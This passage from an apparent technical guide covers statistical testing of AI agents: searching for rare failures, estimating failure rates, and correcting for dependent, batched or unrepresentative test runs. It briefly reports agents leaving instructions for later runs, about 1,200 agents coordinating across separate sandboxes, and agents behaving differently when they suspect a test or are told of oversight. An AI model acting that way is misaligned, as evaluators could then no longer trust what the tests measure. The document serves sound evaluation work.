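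The algorithm receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end of the episode, it receives a bonus if the system failed and a penalty if it did not. The penalty is smaller if the system came close to failing, which helps the algorithm improve before it has found any failure.

Lee and colleagues used a *tree search*, which records the sequences tried so far and extends the promising ones while still trying others. They could not save the internal state of the system they tested, so they returned to earlier points by replaying the same random seeds from the start.

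#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The system was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and a failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, direct sampling found none in the same computing time.

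In some of the three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three aircraft the same vertical instruction, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers of ACAS X already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found some sequence of manoeuvres that led to a near-collision. It is not a collision rate, and Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that made a near-collision likely. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, because, as Lee and colleagues state, a search that finds nothing may have missed a failure.

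They also searched for cases in which one system failed and the other did not. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 sequences that led to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under the older system, TCAS, and 39 for which the reverse was true. ACAS X also did better in large simulations, where it reduced the risk by 17 to 54%, but the ratio of 28 to 39 doesn't measure that reduction. A tester could use the same kind of search to find requests that a new version of an agent handles worse than the old one.

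#### Agents that behave randomly

Replaying seeds works only if the same disturbances always produce the same result. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), which tests a simulated car approaching a pedestrian, states that the tested system must be deterministic given the disturbances. Language-model agents usually aren't, even at temperature 0. The tester could store every reply from the model, or restore saved states instead of replaying seeds. After the search finds a failure, the tester should run the same disturbances many times, because a sequence that makes the agent fail in 60 of 100 runs is a different kind of problem from one that does so only once.

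### From one failure to a failure rate

Knowing the most likely failure is enough to start repairing it, but the decision to release an agent may depend on its total failure rate. Suppose the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other failing sequences each have half that probability. The agent then fails about 5 times in 10,000, roughly 500 times the probability of the most likely sequence alone. Delecki and colleagues note that searches tend to converge on a single failure, so they may miss the others.

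Delecki and colleagues estimate the total probability of failure by learning to draw disturbances that often lead to failure, then correcting for this with importance weights. In a simulation of a balancing pendulum, 200 direct runs were all safe, while their method produced falls in both directions. They report more accurate estimates than older methods on four simulated systems. Each weight is a product over the episode's steps, so long episodes remain difficult. Splitting avoids such weights because the tester only chooses which runs to copy and doesn't change how the agent or its environment behaves.

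### Weighted partial responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so a tester can treat a half-written response like a run partway through an episode. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a relative of splitting to these partial responses. Each partial response has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular intervals, the program groups similar responses, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

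For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 partial stories look harmless and 10 look as if they might turn toxic. The program replaces them with 500 of each kind. The harmless-looking stories share a total weight of 0.99 and the suspicious ones share 0.01, so each suspicious story has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious stories and none of the harmless-looking ones turn out toxic, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the stories, but a poor grouping makes it noisier.

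In the main comparison, a model with 33 million parameters continued one fixed story opening, and a classifier scored how toxic the story was. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories put the probability of a toxic one at 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples for each estimate with the new method and repeated each estimate with 40 seeds. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples that would give as much information as one sample from the new method.

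| How the program grouped partial stories | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity (layer 3, latest token), then by toxicity | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| By the model's internal activity (layer 4, all tokens), then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.16 |

The best grouping was therefore about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the two simplest were worse than direct sampling. A story's toxicity so far is a natural measure of progress, but there is little to detect early on. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 160% of the reference value. The reference value itself has a relative error of 28% because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories. Several mean estimates were within 5% of the reference value, partly by luck.

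Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful requests. With 1,024 samples, their method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 2.2% for a disinformation request and 0.31% for one about illegal goods. The reference estimates from 10,000 direct samples were 2.6% and 0.25%. These events are not very rare, since 1,024 direct samples would have contained about 27 harmful answers to the disinformation request.

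With this method, a tester who later widens the definition of failure can reuse the samples. In a test with a lower threshold for toxicity, the reused samples gave an estimated failure rate of 2.85 in 10,000, against a reference of 2.89. Two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure gave about 1.2 in 10,000, because they had rarely produced the stories that counted as failures only under the wider definition.

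### Prompts that cause extreme responses

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead of the response. Their program uses the geometry of a small model's vocabulary to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. They measure how often a prompt produces a response that is at least 20,000 tokens long or almost entirely repetition.

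The program starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses, which sets a length threshold. It then makes small changes to these prompts, accepts only changes that keep the response above the threshold, and repeats the process. For Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from its own vocabulary, the threshold rose from 440 tokens to 645. In the next set of 1,000, about 331 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, from 2,800 evaluations.

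Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. They estimated a 1.3% probability that GPT-5.4 would produce a 20,000-token response, and a 0.03% probability for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have produced only about one such response.

In four cases, they compared the results with direct sampling from the same distribution of prompts. In all four, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't report a gain in efficiency like the one in the previous study, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked.

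The results also depend heavily on the prompts. One Nemotron model had a 55% probability of giving a very long response when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary, and a 0.9% probability when they were built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as controlled comparisons, not as rates in real use.

### What a test of agents would need

Both studies tested single responses, not agents that use tools over many steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* mentions long-running agents as a motivation, but it also studies language model outputs. Applying these methods to agents requires more than generating longer outputs.

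Copying a refund episode requires a complete saved state of the environment and the agent, whereas copying a half-written response requires only its text. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, say the simulator must be able to restart from an intermediate state and must use new, independent randomness for each restart. A live website meets neither requirement. An agent could also break the second requirement if its software stores and reuses the model's replies, because ten copies would then produce the same episode ten times.

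The first stage also needs many different scenarios. Liu and colleagues estimate a probability for one fixed prompt, whereas the shop wants an average over all its requests. Copying runs later cannot add kinds of customers that were missing at the start. The measure of progress must also include the agent's actions, since an agent can write polite, harmless messages while working on the wrong order.

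Measuring rare failures also requires a very accurate grader. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly reports a failure in 1 of every 1,000 successful runs, about ten out of eleven reported failures will be false. In the four-level example, only about 100 runs end in failure, so a person could read them all, but failures that the grader misses are harder to find.

Before relying on splitting, the tester can try it on a similar but more common failure. If the agent opens a wrong order and asks for consent in 1% of episodes, 10,000 direct runs will measure that rate with a relative error of about 10%, which the tester can compare with an estimate from splitting. Agreement at 1% is encouraging but doesn't validate an estimate of 1 in 10,000, since the rarer failure may happen in ways that the common one doesn't.

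## When test episodes are not independent or not representative

The error bars and failure bounds described so far assume that each run is an independent draw from the situations the tester wants to learn about. If runs influence each other or share an outside influence, they carry less information than the same number of independent runs, and the usual error bar is too small. If the test conditions differ from those of real use, the estimate is wrong on average, and more runs will not correct it. Some problems both shift the estimate and make the error bar too small.

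| Problem | Estimate | Usual error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Memory carried from one episode to the next | Biased if real episodes start fresh | Too small |
| Files, accounts or services shared by simultaneous runs | Usually biased | Too small |
| Runs launched in one batch | Right on average over typical batches, but any one batch may be far off | Too small |
| Models, tools or websites that change during the test | A mixture of versions | Does not cover the difference between versions |
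| Episodes cut off by a time or cost limit | Biased unless users face the same limit | Does not cover the bias |
| Scenarios chosen because earlier agents failed them | Biased | Does not cover the bias |
| Agents that recognise a test | Biased | Does not cover the bias |

### Memory carried from one episode to the next

Suppose the refund agent can keep notes and nobody deletes them between episodes. It succeeds 60% of the time without notes. After its first episode, it is equally likely to write a useful note about the return policy, which raises its success rate to 80%, or a misleading one, which lowers it to 40%.

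A tester who runs 100 episodes in a row will therefore see a success rate near 80% or near 40%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 4 or 5 points, but results are typically about 20 points from the 60% average. Running another 100 episodes in the same sequence would hardly help, because they would depend on the same note. If useful notes were more common than misleading ones, the average over many sequences would be above 60%, and the test would overestimate the success rate of an agent that starts afresh with every customer.

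*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and other material that later runs found and used.

A success rate that rises or falls during the test may be a sign of carry-over, but an overloaded server can cause the same trend. To separate the two, the tester can run the same scenarios in two series over the same period and reset everything before each run in only one series. Changing the order at random also helps, because a scenario's result should not depend on which scenarios came before it. It also stops the same scenarios from always benefiting or suffering from carry-over, though it does not remove the carry-over itself.

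If the agent starts afresh in real use, the tester should reset everything before every run, including the database, files, the agent's notes, browser logins, stored tool results, background processes and accounts on outside services. The tester should then compare the restored state with a reference copy, since a reset command can fail or miss something. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. They found explicit descriptions of what was reset or deliberately kept for eight, but explicit evidence for counting runs as separate trials for only three. A single reviewer judged the documents, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that their documentation omits.

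The scoring program can also leave changes in the environment it checks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring program that did this because a step to restore the environment was missing. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, when it should have been 65.5%. Correcting the fault lowered agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed the order of the best ones. Scoring a finished episode twice can reveal such a fault. The tester can then replay the agent's recorded actions in a clean environment and score the result, without running the agent again.

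### Sequences of episodes as observations

Resetting before every run is wrong if the agent keeps its memory in real use. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENT-RISK* that tests started from a clean state mispredicted live runs in a shared workspace. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating the whole connected stream of episodes as the unit of analysis when persistence is part of the task.

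If the shop clears the agent's notes after every 50 customers, the tester can draw 20 sequences of 50 scenarios, start each with an empty memory, and keep the notes until the sequence ends. Each sequence's success rate counts as one observation. With the useful and misleading notes from the earlier example, these rates have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so their mean has a standard error of 4.6 points. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would understate the standard error as 1.5 points.

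The tester should also report success by position in the sequence. An agent that improves steadily from 60% on the first customer to 80% on the fiftieth has the same average as one that declines steadily from 80% to 60%. Pass^k does not have its usual meaning here, because it assumes independent attempts and these attempts affect each other.

### Files, accounts and services shared by simultaneous runs

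Two runs can affect each other even if neither agent has a memory. If both runs use the same customer account, one agent may return the water bottle before the other looks up the order.

Casheekar and Tangirala showed that one run can change another's result. They used recorded tool calls, so no difference could come from an agent's choices. Run A called a service to change a value, either at once or after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Run B started with fresh files but used the same service, and passed only if its own starting value was still there at scoring. Run A's change made run B fail in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair with a delay.

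No such failures occurred in 200 pairs when each run stored its value under a separate name. None occurred either when the tester waited for A's change, then restored B's starting value and checked it. The experiment added the delays deliberately, so it does not estimate how often this happens in published tests. It does show that an early reset can fail when A's change arrives after B's setup and undoes it. Without a delay, the setup overwrote A's change.

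Benchmarks differ in what their runs share. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), runs in a common WebArena setup share applications and accounts, and rules limit which tasks can run at the same time. τ-bench's shop creates fresh data for every run.

Running agents in separate environments does not guarantee that their results are independent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a case at OpenAI in which agents coordinated during an evaluation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents, running in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). If half of 1,200 runs succeeded, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But if all the runs belonged to one linked group,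 the tester would have a single observation and could not calculate a standard error from it.

To look for unknown links between runs, the tester can put a different invented word in each run's files and search the other runs' records for it. The tester can also run some scenarios both alone and alongside others and compare the results. Both checks can miss a link, so the tester still needs to block access between runs.

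If some runs turn out to be linked, the tester should group them and calculate the error bar from the groups, for example by resampling whole groups. If run 1 affected run 2 and run 2 affected run 3, all three belong in one group. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. Grouping corrects the error bar but not the estimated success rate, because run B still failed in three quarters of the pairs. Measuring how often run B succeeds by itself would require new, isolated runs.

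### Runs launched in one batch

Runs launched together share servers, network conditions and temporary faults. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can change coding agents' scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between leading models.

Suppose the shop runs 200 different scenarios in 10 batches of 20. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the outcomes of any two runs in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect, introduced earlier for correlated steps within an episode, applies here too:

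$$1 + (20-1)\times 0.1 = 2.9, \qquad \frac{200}{2.9} \approx 69.$$

The 200 runs therefore give about as precise an estimate as 69 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.9 points instead of 3.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 implies substantial differences between batches. A single outcome has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the batches' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.24}$, or about 15 points.

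| Batches | Runs per batch | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 18 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 69 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Ten batches are equivalent to at most 100 independent runs, however large the batches are, so the tester should spread the runs over more occasions. With only one batch, the results look just as precise because they don't show how much other batches would differ.

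As with repeated runs of a scenario, the tester can calculate the correct standard error from the variation between the ten batches' success rates, without knowing the correlation. Ten rates give only a rough estimate of that variation, so a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. In the example, the interval is about ±13 points, compared with ±7 if the tester ignores the batches.

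*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) treats even 14 batches as few, so it checks for a trend across them with a *wild cluster bootstrap*. The method multiplies the unexplained part of each batch's results by one random number per batch, then recalculates the trend. Repeating this 999 times estimates how often chance alone would produce a trend as large as the observed one.

#### Comparing agents within the same batches

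If agent A runs on Monday and agent B on Tuesday, a difference between the days looks like a difference between the agents. Running each agent more times on its own day would not help. The tester should run both agents in every batch, in random order, on the same scenarios where possible.

Suppose two agents each get 100 runs on separate scenarios, and a bad batch lowers either agent's success rate by the same amount. If each agent runs in its own five batches of 20, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 11.8 percentage points. If they share ten batches, with ten runs per agent in each, the standard error falls to 6.6 points because the batch effects cancel. An effect that harms only one agent, such as a time limit that affects only the slower one, would not cancel.

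*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) shows how much scores can change between batches. Four trained models repeated a batch of 19 shopping tasks, with four runs per task and the same settings. Their scores, which measure the share of required database changes made correctly, moved by −4, +6, +11 and +16 points. Run-to-run variation could explain much of this. If the variance within tasks were 0.15, as in the earlier refund example, chance alone would give each change a standard deviation of about 6 points. The average rise of 7 points is harder to explain by chance, but four models are too few to be sure. Comparing models within one batch is an easy precaution in either case.

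#### Pairs of runs within and across batches

Repeated runs of a scenario can show whether batches matter. If they do, two runs from the same batch should agree more often than two runs from different batches. Let $m_{\text{same}}$ and $m_{\text{cross}}$ be the shares of pairs in which both runs succeed, and let $p$ be the overall success rate. Using only tasks with both kinds of pair, Zhao estimates the extra correlation within batches as

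$$\frac{m_{\text{same}} - m_{\text{cross}}}{p - m_{\text{cross}}}.$$

If runs in different batches are independent, the denominator is the variance within scenarios. Suppose the success rate is 60%, and both runs succeed in 45% of pairs from different batches and 46.5% of pairs from the same batch. The extra correlation is then 0.015/0.15 = 0.1. This 0.1 is a share of the variance within scenarios, whereas the 0.1 in the batch example was a share of the total variance.

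Zhao applied this check to METR's two data sets, treating a gap of more than an hour between start times as the beginning of a new batch. The estimates were −0.04 and 0.01, with 95% intervals of −0.18 to 0.09 and −0.11 to 0.12. These results do not rule out a problem, because in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the check detected it only 5 to 13% of the time, hardly above the 5% false-alarm rate. Spreading runs over many batches from the start is safer than relying on this check afterwards.

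### Models, tools and websites that change during the test

Suppose an AI company updates the refund agent's model after 120 of 200 runs, and its success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The average over all 200 runs is 62%, which matches neither version's rate. If the tester ran all the refunds before the exchanges, the agent will also appear worse at exchanges.

Randomising the order prevents this confusion because each version then receives both kinds of request about equally often. The average still mixes the two versions, so the tester should record the version of every component, stop when one changes, and report each version's results separately. Using saved copies of web pages and fixed model versions reduces the number of changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model, a tool, or the software that runs the model can also change while its name stays the same.

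The tester can detect unannounced changes by repeating a small set of control scenarios throughout the test. With 50 control runs before a change and 50 after it, and a variance of 0.15 within scenarios, the difference has a standard error of about 8 points. The tester would probably notice a 20-point fall but miss a 5-point one.

If the date of a change is unknown, the tester can compare results before and after every possible date and take the largest difference. *Reliability of AI Agents* does this for dates between the third and twelfth of its 14 batches. A large difference is more likely to appear by chance when many dates are tried, so this method needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

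Reviewers can change too. If a stricter one takes over halfway through, scores will fall even though the agent is the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* estimates each reviewer's strictness separately and puts all batch results on one reviewer's scale. This works only if the reviewers score enough of the same episodes to separate differences between reviewers from differences between batches. The tester can create this overlap by having a later reviewer rescore some earlier episodes.

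Changes during testing also distort measures of consistency such as pass^2, the probability that two runs of the same scenario both succeed. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one scenario from 90% to 10%. Pass^2 is 81% before the update and 1% after it. Pairing one run from before the update with one from after gives 9%, which is wrong for both versions.

### Episodes cut off by a time or cost limit

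Suppose 120 of 200 runs succeed, 50 fail, and 30 reach a ten-minute limit. Counting those 30 as failures gives a success rate of 60%. Leaving them out gives 120/170, or 71%. If all 30 would have succeeded with more time, the rate would be 75%.

If customers leave after ten minutes, 60% is the right figure, because the limit is part of the task. If the tester set the limit only to save money, the results show that between 60 and 75% of these runs would have succeeded with more time. The figure of 71% is right only if the unfinished runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful because difficult requests tend to take longer.

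Mustahsan and colleagues counted any answer that took more than 120 seconds as wrong, to reflect real use. This suits a user who gives up after two minutes but underestimates a slow agent whose users would wait. To estimate the limit's effect, the tester can save the state of unfinished runs and continue a random sample of them. For example, if 120 of 200 runs succeed within the limit and 30 are unfinished, the tester might continue 15 of those 30. If 6 of the 15 succeed, about 12 of the 30 probably would, and the estimated success rate rises from 60% with the limit to 132/200, or 66%, without it.

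*ETA* (2026) counts running out of time, calls or tokens as failure under the stated budget, but counts infrastructure faults, such as a crash of the test's own server, separately. It requires testers to set the rules for excluding runs before they see the results. If a fault may have affected one agent in a paired comparison, the whole pair is invalid. Otherwise, a tester could dismiss one agent's failures as technical problems while counting the other's.

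Leaving out episodes that failed for technical reasons can still cause bias if those failures are more common on certain tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 67% and 71%. Reporting this range requires no assumption about the 23 missing tasks.

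Scoring an episode the moment it stops can also miss actions that are still in progress. In another part of their experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala checked whether a requested change had succeeded. They recorded 50 successes in 200 runs when they scored immediately, and 200 when they waited for the change to finish. The tester should therefore wait for every pending action, or cancel it and confirm the cancellation. Six of the ten benchmarks that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed had no stated rule for unfinished work.

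Testers can still use unfinished runs if they measure the hazard, which is the probability of failing at each step. An unfinished run counts as not failing at every step it completed and is left out of the calculation for later steps. This is valid only if reaching the limit is unrelated to the risk of failing later. An agent stuck in a loop breaks this condition, because the loop uses up its time and also makes failure likely.

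### Scenarios chosen because earlier agents failed them

Developers often collect scenarios that an agent failed and use them to test the next version. This focuses attention on weaknesses but makes improvement look larger than it is, because some of the failures happened by chance.

Take the earlier example in which an agent succeeds 60% of the time, with a variance of 0.15 within scenarios. The tester runs 1,000 scenarios once and keeps the 400 or so that fail. If $\theta$ is the agent's true success rate on a scenario, its expected success rate when it tries the failed ones again is

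$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-\theta]} = \frac{0.15}{0.40} = 37.5\%.$$

The unchanged agent appears to improve from 0% to 37.5%. Running the old agent again removes this error, but the comparison is still unfair. A new agent that also succeeds on 60% of all scenarios, but whose weaknesses are unrelated to the old agent's, would succeed on 60% of the selected ones. It would look 22.5 points better than the old agent despite being no better overall.

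Selection also affects what an audit can show. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It found at least 59.4% of these tasks faulty, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Dropping tasks that every model or no model solves also causes bias, even though such tasks seem to reveal little about which model is better. In simulations based on METR's data, Zhao found that this filter raised the estimate of $1/k$ by 0.15 to 0.32, while the bias without it was at most 0.02 in either direction. A value of 1 means a constant hazard and lower values mean a rising one, so the filter could hide a rising hazard.

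The simplest remedy is to estimate the overall success rate from a fresh random sample and report old failures separately. The tester can also combine old failures with old successes if they know the chance of selecting each one. Suppose the new test includes all 400 scenarios the agent failed and a random 60 of the 600 it passed. Each of the 60 should count ten times because it represents ten scenarios in the original set. If the unchanged agent runs on all 460, its expected success rate is 37.5% on the old failures and 75% on the old successes. The weighted result is 0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 75%, which equals the correct overall rate of 60%.

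### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if something in the scenario suggests a test, such as an invented company name or unrealistic timing. Suppose the refund agent asks for consent 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs but only 2% of real conversations, it will ask for consent in 89% of test runs and about 80% of real conversations. More test runs would measure the 89% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 80%.

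Searching the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing the runs that show suspicion with the rest can also mislead, because the strangest scenarios may cause both suspicion and mistakes.

A controlled comparison changes only the possible clue that an episode is a test. For example, the tester can run the same scenarios with invented and realistic company names, assigned at random, and compare how often the agent asks for consent. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison using a control that stops an agent when it attempts a risky action. When they announced the control in the agent's instructions, more episodes ended early than predicted from records of episodes without the announcement. When they did not announce it, the results were compatible with the prediction.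 This shows that information about oversight can change an agent's behaviour, but it does not measure how often agents recognise ordinary tests.

Zhao and colleagues also state that test results can be applied to real use only if the clues present in real use also occurred in testing. If some test runs look exactly like real conversations to the agent, the tester can base the estimate on those. If every test run contains a clue that real conversations lack, reweighting the runs cannot correct the estimate, just as reweighting old logs cannot represent actions missing from them. The tester then needs more realistic scenarios or a sample of real episodes that are scored in the same way, without the agent being told which ones will be scored.
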